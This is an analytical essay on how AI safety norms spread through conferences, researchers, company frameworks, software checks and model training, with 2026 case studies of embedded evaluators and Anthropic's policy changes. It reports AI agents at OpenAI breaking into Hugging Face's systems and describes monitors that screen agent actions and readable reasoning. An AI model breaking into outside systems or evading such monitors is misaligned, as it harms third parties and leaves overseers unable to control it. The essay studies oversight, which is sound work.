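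Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require authors to submit a plan for ethical review before they can submit the full paper. They also want reviewers who know the subject better, because authors readily dismiss criticism that seems to rest on a misunderstanding. Their main recommendation is to require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags, confidentially, whenever they resubmit. An independent ethics reviewer at the next conference would then examine the same concern without seeing the old review or scores. Authors could no longer avoid an ethics concern by resubmitting a rejected paper to another conference, though they could still publish the work without one.

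Early review may not work either. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers applying for grants to list their projects' risks. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Asked why, they told interviewers they had lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. Those who did better had brought in specialists from other fields. A plan-review stage at an AI conference would probably need such specialists too, and it would add work to a system that already relies on volunteers.

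Reviewers also struggle when the profession hasn't decided what is acceptable. In 2015 the committee of a networking conference debated a paper that had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without telling them. The committee eventually published it with a statement at the top pointing out the ethical problem. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm was still emerging. A review rule can't settle that kind of disagreement among reviewers, though it can quickly spread a norm they already share.

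The argument that review comes too late to change research is weaker for a permanent rule than for a single flag. An author can't easily predict that one reviewer in four will object to a dataset, but everyone who submits to EMNLP now knows before starting a project that the paper will need a limitations section. If reviewers also asked what the authors had done to reduce those limitations, a team could plan for the question from the start. A rule that stays the same for several years may therefore change research more than its effects in the first review cycle suggest. NeurIPS didn't keep its impact statement requirement long enough to have that effect, and the studies of limitations sections haven't yet tested for it.

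### How much frontier development passes through peer review

A conference can decide whether to publish a paper but not whether a company releases a model, and the release decision usually matters more for AI safety.

Ashurst and colleagues found that 122 papers (6 per cent) at NeurIPS 2020 had only industry authors and another 613 (32 per cent) had authors from both industry and universities. The impact-statement rule therefore applied to company researchers on nearly two papers in five. Google alone appeared on 13 per cent of papers. These figures measure how much of the conference's research came from companies, but how much of the companies' research went to the conference matters more. The figures are also six years old. Frontier developers now have far more money at stake, which presumably makes them less willing to describe their best training methods to competitors.

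The longest impact statement of 2020 came from a frontier developer, OpenAI. Its paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, included 4,337 words on misuse, bias and energy use. The paper's list of contributions named people who had worked mainly on those questions, and the paper won one of the conference's best-paper awards. The norm of stating limits would be strong if every developer wrote such statements, but rejecting this paper over its statement would not have kept GPT-3 out of use. OpenAI had begun giving outside developers access to the model in June 2020, and the conference took place in December.

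There is a little evidence on whether companies are as candid as universities when they do publish. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared papers whose authors all worked for large companies with papers that had no such authors. They found that 56.6 per cent of the company papers admitted a narrow scope, compared with 63.6 per cent of the others. Companies can afford to run more tests, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in scope. The comparison also used a Forbes list of the world's largest public companies, which leaves out privately held firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers.

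Conference rules best suit the norm of stating limitations, because researchers state them in the paper itself. Organisers could also require any paper presenting a powerful new model to report tests for dangerous capabilities or name the outsiders who evaluated it. A university group would have to comply. A frontier developer that disliked the rule could skip the conference and release the model with its own report, with little harm to its business. Whether it tested the model anyway would depend on its own release rules and the law.

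Conference rules can still influence frontier developers through the people those developers hire. A doctoral student who has written a limitations section for every paper may keep writing them in a company's internal reports, at least if colleagues there want to read them. A student in the last year of a doctorate may have authority over a design in only two to seven years. The rules also apply to many outside academics who study companies' models. If reviewers required these academics to state exactly which version of a model they tested and under what conditions, developers would find it harder to dismiss their results.

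## Norms carried by researchers already in the field

Norms can spread among people already in the field without any rule, because researchers care what researchers elsewhere think of them. Respected researchers first state the norm in public, and their colleagues learn that other people hold it too. Ignoring it then starts to damage the reputation of a researcher or a company, and eventually employers change what they do. A company's own researchers can also object to the release of a model, which a conference has no power to stop.

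Norms can spread quickly among researchers already in the field. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave a team access 33 days later, and OpenAI announced agreements for more limited access after 65 days. By comparison, a doctoral student who takes a new elective in the final year needs two to seven years to reach a position of authority. But the companies had reasons to act besides their peers' opinion, and a promise made this quickly may not last.

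### How large a minority has to be

Finnemore and Sikkink were writing about states when they guessed that a norm tips at about a third of members. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a tipping point among individuals. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group played in random pairs, and both partners saw the same face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, and didn't know how many people were playing. Every group soon settled on a single name.

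The researchers then added confederates to each group to keep pushing a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, and an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary players had adopted the new name by the last round. In the other five, they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the ordinary players switched. The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

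A quarter of a group can change the group's convention because people have short memories. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the game, each player chooses the name they expect to earn the best reward, based on roughly their last dozen encounters. A player who meets several confederates in a row therefore switches to the new name, and the people she meets next encounter it more often. If there are too few confederates, players who switch soon switch back.

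By the earlier estimates for AI, if a safety norm spread as fast as open science did, about 18 per cent of the fast-growing workforce would follow it after three years, counting both veterans and newly taught entrants. That is below the largest minority that failed to tip a group in the experiment. In the slow-growing workforce the figure would be about 30 per cent, which would have been enough. However, the confederates in the experiment never gave up, whereas many of those veterans and entrants would follow the norm only when it was convenient.

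Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. In their model, a mild preference for the old convention raises it only a little. But results from a naming game may not apply to AI safety norms, because a new name is no harder to use than the old one, while following a safety norm takes time and can delay a product.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an engineer gains *r* in standing whenever she does what the colleague she is dealing with expects, and loses *r* whenever she doesn't. Following the norm also costs her *c* in extra work. If a share *p* of her colleagues expect her to follow it, doing so is worth r(2p − 1) − c on average, and ignoring it is worth −r(2p − 1). She is better off following the norm when:

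p > 1/2 + c/(4r)

If following the norm costs her nothing (*c* = 0), she follows it once more than half of the colleagues she deals with expect it. If *c* equals *r*, more than three quarters must expect it. Once *c* reaches 2*r*, she won't follow it even if all of them expect it. These are thresholds for one person, not the size of the minority needed to start a change, but a higher cost makes both harder to reach. For a company that would lose customers by delaying a release, *c* may be very large.

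The game also gave every player equal influence, while a few people at a frontier developer decide when to release a model. Centola thinks the effect suits workplaces well because, as he points out in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* (2018), employees spend most of the day coordinating with one another and follow conventions to show that they are good colleagues. That is plausible for an easy habit within one company, such as recording failed tests, but less so for a norm that costs the company money while its competitors ignore it.

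### Asilomar

The best-known case of scientists restraining their own field took less than two years from the first public appeal to official rules. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including some that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until the risks were clearer. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

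Researchers appear to have respected the pause, so practice changed well before any guidelines existed. The conditions for compliance were unusually good. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had recently developed a key technique, and the people who had to stop were mostly scientists who ran their own laboratories. The National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research and could make its guidelines a condition of funding.

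There was also little business to protect yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, an early biotechnology company, only two months before the guidelines came out, and the guidelines did not bind private companies. AI companies were already worth a great deal before anyone proposed comparable restraint, and the researchers who sign letters usually don't control what their employers train.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

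Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs that a model is doing something its developers don't want. In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, non-profit groups and elsewhere published a joint paper on keeping this possible. They urged developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and to consider this when deciding how to train and release the model. The paper did not commit the researchers' employers to these steps.

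OpenAI, at least, already had a similar practice. When it launched its first reasoning model in September 2024, it explained that it did not train the model's written reasoning to comply with its policies, because it wanted the reasoning to remain an honest record. In March 2025, some of its researchers publicly advised other developers to take similar care. The practice therefore predates the joint paper, which added evidence that researchers at competing companies approved of it. Colleagues learn that a norm exists by seeing this kind of approval.

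Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies keep to the norm, because companies train their models in private. A company might even break it by accident without anyone noticing for some time. Outsiders may soon be able to check more. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a plan for the evaluation group Apollo Research to test several claims about OpenAI's models, including that people could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developer's intentions.

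Following the norm has probably required little sacrifice so far. Ord wanted a norm against making reasoning illegible in exchange for better performance, and the real test would come when a company could make that trade. A company that turned down a large performance gain while a competitor took it would bear the full cost *c*.

### A call to slow down

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the theme in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". As NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, he urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves the capabilities of its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

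Endorsing a letter or an essay changes practice only if a company then develops its models more slowly than it otherwise would have, which outsiders can rarely measure. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, had an unusual opportunity to study Anthropic's internal data and interview its employees. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

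This doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored its own call, since most of the period came before Amodei's essay and even before the July letter. Amodei was also asking the whole industry to slow down, and a company that did so alone might fall behind. But there was also no sign that Anthropic was slowing down. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR thought the pace could by default accelerate further. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to show investors that its models were improving.

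### Letting evaluators into the company

Frontier developers let outsiders evaluate their models long before the pledges of September 2026. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. In both cases, the evaluators could test the model but could not inspect the company that made it.

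In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught such an incident, because the problem began much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. And some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it hoped to do this work itself, but that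 doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei and Altman promise embedded evaluators | Pledge |
| 29 September | Apollo publishes its argument for them | Statement |
| 14 October | METR proposes terms for evaluators' work | Statement |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that a METR team has started to receive access | Change in practice |
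| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four organisations | Narrower change, just beginning |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the METR team's access as "employee-like". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs approval before publishing.

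Redactions can still remove important evidence. On 5 November, METR published its findings on the speed of Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish pointed out that this work had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, but it does show what an outside group can achieve with deep access. METR was also able to publish a disagreement with Anthropic, which goes beyond certifying the company's account. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

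OpenAI's programme is more limited. It signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each to work on particular questions. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months and publish two reports. They can't publish what they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

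Critics responded quickly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper on readable reasoning, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators and was one of three safety employees it had recently dismissed. He wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back.

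OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company felt it had to justify itself, as the United States did over its land mines in Korea, which suggests that the norm had reached it. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell short of Altman's commitment. He seems right, although the first phase may still lead to fuller access.

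It is uncertain how much of this came from peers. Altman matched Amodei's promise within a day, which looks like one company responding to another. But both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent evaluators, and OpenAI presented its programme as supporting that commitment. OpenAI was also under legal pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the week of the announcement, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Without the attack, the companies might have made the same pledges much later or not at all.

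Both companies also choose their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access and computing credit. An evaluator that publishes unwelcome findings might not be invited back, and a company can withdraw voluntary access more easily than access required by law. Written company safety frameworks could make such access more durable.

### How widely researchers share the concern

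Peer pressure works only if enough people care, and surveys give some idea of how many do. The research group AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences whether society should give AI safety research more priority. In 2016, 49 per cent said more or much more. The figure was 69 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the sudden fame of chatbots can't explain it.

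The 2023 respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so a norm of doing more safety research had far broader support than a norm of slowing down, at least at the time. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited to the survey replied, and those who worry about AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found a similar level of general concern, with 78 per cent agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. The experts fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent that people might fail to control. The sample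 was small, but it suggests that many researchers support safety in general without knowing much about the arguments behind particular measures.

Neither survey shows whether researchers think their colleagues expect anything of them. If AI researchers underestimate their colleagues' support, as the landlords described earlier did, an open letter signed by many well-known researchers could change their behaviour without changing their opinions.

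Publications are a better measure of what researchers do. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 per cent) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025. The largest jump in share came between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent. A topic can evidently spread through a field much faster than universities revise their guidelines.

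The subjects of the safety papers also changed. The share about how models work internally fell from 56 per cent in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while the share about attacking, constraining or testing models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. The 2020 figures are unstable because there were so few papers, but one would expect this shift once companies started selling chatbots that people could misuse.

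Only about 1 per cent of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about the practices that matter most for releasing a frontier model: 11 on evaluating dangerous capabilities and 13 on audits or third-party evaluation. By this count, the growth of safety research has done very little to make two of the three norms discussed here respectable conference topics.

The count has important limits. It assigns each paper only one main topic and leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears. Silva and Oduro also defined safety narrowly. They agreed with only 27 per cent of the safety labels in another study, which counted general robustness as safety.

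The study set out to find whose harms AI safety researchers consider. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in the abstract, and none named Black communities, although research elsewhere has documented racial harm from AI systems. This also matters for norms, because if colleagues approve of testing whether a model could help build a weapon, but not of testing whether it treats Black users worse, researchers will learn to do only the first.

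### A separate community

The people who state safety norms don't always talk to the people who need to adopt them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community with its own funders, training programmes and online forums, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Until recently, most academics considered its concerns about human extinction "very fringe", according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. In 2023, he listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at mainstream conferences: they already worked with the people they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

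Silva and Oduro's figures are weak evidence against this. They found that 97.1 per cent of safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences rather than at conferences on AI ethics, but the mainstream conferences published 97.5 per cent of all the papers in the collection, so the rate would have been almost the same if authors had chosen at random. The study also can't count work that safety researchers post on a forum and never submit.

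This separation both helps and hinders the spread of norms. A small community can agree on a norm in weeks because its members know and trust each other. Many also have friends or former colleagues at frontier developers, and those ties may affect release decisions more than the opinion of a thousand university researchers. But a mainstream researcher who never reads the forums won't learn that others hold the norm, and one who distrusts the community may resist the norm because of its source. Close ties also make criticism harder. METR's founder and several of its researchers previously worked at frontier developers, so they understand the companies well but may share some of their assumptions.

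Safety research has become more popular in universities since then. Naomi Saphra, who studies the internal workings of models at Harvard, told Transformer that it is now a "super, super hot topic" there. Applications to MATS, the mentoring programme, have risen about twentyfold in three years. If these students go on to work throughout computer science, the separation should shrink, though this would take longer than it takes a company to invite evaluators.

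### Dissent and competition

Some influential people openly reject the norms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump both disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Nvidia supplies much of the hardware for training AI, so it benefits when developers build more. Huang's opposition doesn't prevent Anthropic from slowing down, but it gives companies that don't want to slow down a respectable ally. They then lose less reputation by refusing, which weakens peer pressure.

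Companies also influence which norms their researchers can state in public. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous and concern one company, but if they are accurate, researchers elsewhere will hear less about problems than those inside the company know.

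Competition can help a norm spread, as when Altman matched Amodei's promise, because a company may not want to look less careful than its rival. But competition also limits what the norm can achieve. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's report partly to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. By that reasoning, companies will withhold more of an evaluator's findings as those findings reveal more about what makes a model powerful.

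## Company rules, tools and AI systems as carriers of norms

A company can get its staff to follow a norm without persuading each of them. Management can make the norm a requirement for releasing a model. Engineers can build it into the software that trains and tests models, or developers can train it into the AI systems that now do much of the work. None of these methods requires waiting for students to graduate, but a few people control whether the norm stays in place, and they can drop it as quickly as they adopted it.

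### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic defined the safeguards for the nearest capability levels in detail and left those for later levels largely undefined.

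Anthropic hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that competitors would copy it. Both happened to some extent. To meet its standard for chemical and biological weapons, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated them in May 2025, 20 months after the first policy. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, though Google DeepMind took eight.

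| Date | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy | One company |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a framework | One company |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework | One company |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies, meeting in Seoul, promise to publish frameworks | Companies, at a summit of governments |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53, in force from January 2026 | State government |
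| December 2025 | New York passes the RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | State government |

The idea therefore went from one company's policy to a law in force in a little over two years, while a new elective takes four to ten years to produce a single senior practitioner. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for both state laws and the European Union's AI Act.

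These laws do much more to ensure that a framework exists than to control its content. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it, but can change it as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic addresses its legal duties partly in a separate document, so it can revise its voluntary policy even more freely.

### The pledge Anthropic removed

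In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

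Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the pause, but it explains why the company found the old policy hard to keep. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Some safeguards for later levels also seemed impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

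Some of this is reasonable, since a promise that nobody can keep does little for safety. But the pledge was meant for the case where capabilities advanced faster than safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew it as that case became more likely. The change also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. In them, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers think the company broke its word, and some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worth nothing.

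Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to publish a roadmap of goals on which it grades itself. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February risk report on automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poor framing. In November, METR found that Anthropic's public report from August "overall understates" how fast the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

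Neither criticism could stop a release. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Anthropic's McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood, according to ETV Bharat. If Cotra and McCandlish disagree, Anthropic decides what its policy requires.

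The company can also keep changing that policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's list of later versions show eight versions between September 2023 and the end of May 2026. The first lasted 13 months, while versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 each lasted less than six weeks. Many of the revisions may be minor, and a policy for a fast-changing technology should change. But when employees argue for delaying a release, they can rely little on a rule that management can replace within weeks.

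### Whether beliefs outlast rules

Management can't change employees' beliefs by publishing a new document, which suggests that a norm they sincerely hold should last longer than a rule. Some employees act on their beliefs even when it hurts their own interests. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in his resignation post. Social scientists who had adopted an open-science practice had usually followed it in their latest project, so habits that people choose for themselves can persist.

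But beliefs did not stop Anthropic from removing its pause pledge, even though the company probably employs an unusually large share of people who worry about catastrophic risks. Coxon kept his belief but lost whatever influence he had inside the company. Beliefs also fade, as airline pilots' acceptance of the cockpit training did.

Fast growth also makes an unwritten norm harder to maintain. In the earlier example of a fast-growing workforce, about two thirds of the staff are new after three years, and somebody has to tell them what the founders expected. Anthropic credits its policy with making the importance of safeguards clear to a large and growing organisation. A written rule can therefore help create beliefs that might remain after the rule is gone.

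OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 fits either view. Ghaffary notes that the company paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Staff who cared about safety would have wanted a pause, but so would managers who feared another attack or a lawsuit. Better evidence would be whether a team keeps running a safety test after management stops requiring it. Only people inside the company could observe that, so it is a good question for embedded evaluators.

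### Norms built into software

Engineers can build a norm into their tools so that it is hard to break by accident, even for people who were never taught it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated reviewer, a version of Claude, that checks each proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. After testing the reviewer on old code, Anthropic estimated that such checks would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

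The same approach could work for dangerous-capability tests. Release software could block a model's release until someone attached the results. If the tests already existed, the team that maintains the software could probably add this check within weeks, and it would apply equally to a new graduate and a founder. But anyone with the right permissions could switch it off with a few lines of code. Outsiders might never learn of that change, whereas they can see most revisions to Anthropic's policy because the company publishes marked-up copies. It is also hard to check the quality of a test automatically, so a team could meet the requirement with a poor one, much as authors can meet NeurIPS's requirement with a carelessly completed checklist.

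Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents shows how many actions software can check. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that a monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out. That month the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A second system reviews records of the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

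Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged records at one or two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, so this system sends about one in every one to two million to a person. No workforce could read them all, so the people who decide what the monitors look for have more say over the agents' conduct than the people who read the 50 cases. The figures can't show how many harmful actions both systems missed.

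### Norms trained into AI systems

Developers can also train a model to behave carefully. Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude that sets out how it wants the model to act, and uses it in training. The people who write the constitution and design the training choose the norms. A change takes roughly as long as producing the next model, usually some months, and then reaches every agent that runs on that model at once, rather than spreading gradually along Rogers's S-curve.

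The result is closer to a trained habit than to a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because nobody has established whether a model has anything like beliefs about what others expect of it. If the goal is making sure a test gets run, the difference may not matter much, as long as the habit is reliable.

Training isn't yet a reliable enough way to make AI systems follow norms. Anthropic's roadmap includes a goal of introducing measures "to ensure Claude behaves according to its constitution", which the company would probably not need if training already ensured this. AI agents broke into outside systems that same year. Training can also have effects that developers didn't intend, as Harvard's students found when they reproduced emergent misalignment for their entrance task. Anthropic warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as those models build their successors.

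Such faults are more dangerous when every copy of a model shares them. A thousand copies may all leave out the same test for the same reason, whereas among a thousand engineers with different training, a few would probably notice that it was missing. Developers can reduce this risk by having a different model or people check the work. They can also accidentally weaken a trained habit when the next round of training improves something else.

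### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, measured as the share of lines added to its production code that it can attribute to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code. The company considers the figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and automatic tools generated some of the remaining lines.

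Lines of code are a better measure of typing than of decisions. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If a fifth of that code did not come from Claude, that fifth alone would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Claude's 80 per cent share may therefore reflect a large amount of extra code more than a drop in how much people write, although one employee reported writing no code for about five months.

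The second figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. By the company's own assessment, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is level 4 on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). More than 90 per cent of the work in August was at level 3 or above. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.

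None of the work reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level an AI system would find a problem, work out a solution, then build, test and deploy it with no person involved. When Claude "leads" a task, somebody has still set the task and is supervising it, at least formally.

Both figures come from Anthropic, which based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI-made work carries risks. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like these.

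METR's study supports the broad picture. Its researchers found that people remained in control and that most of the speed-up came from using AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR estimated that the company's overall rate of progress had only about doubled. Employees may be overestimating how much the model helps them, or progress may now be limited by something else, such as computing power or the time colleagues need to review work.

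### Fewer people to persuade

If AI does most of the work, the case for teaching norms to future engineers looks weaker. People's norms affect only the work they do or direct, and an engineer who learned at university to write careful tests may never write any at a company where Claude does it. On this argument, anyone who wants careful tests should train the model to write them, which takes months, rather than wait for students to rise through the company.

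The reply is that people still choose the goals, rules and tests. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the stronger model's best, while two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent in a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and if they had chosen a careless measure of success, the agents would have maximised that instead.

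Other decisions are further from being automated. Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, and managers presumably set that budget. Managers also decide whether to let in outside evaluators. So two of the three norms discussed here, outside evaluation and dangerous-capability testing, still depend heavily on people, even if AI systems run every test.

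Anthropic says each engineer or researcher now directs far more work than before. If so, each person's care or carelessness has a greater effect on safety, which strengthens the case for reaching people who already hold these jobs. Courses should also focus less on writing code and more on deciding what to test and judging whether the results support a release.

It is less certain how long this reply will hold. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude judged the results. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 did better than the person 51 per cent of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. On 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models won about 20 per cent of the time. At their best, people still have better judgement than the models, but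 their advantage seems to be shrinking.

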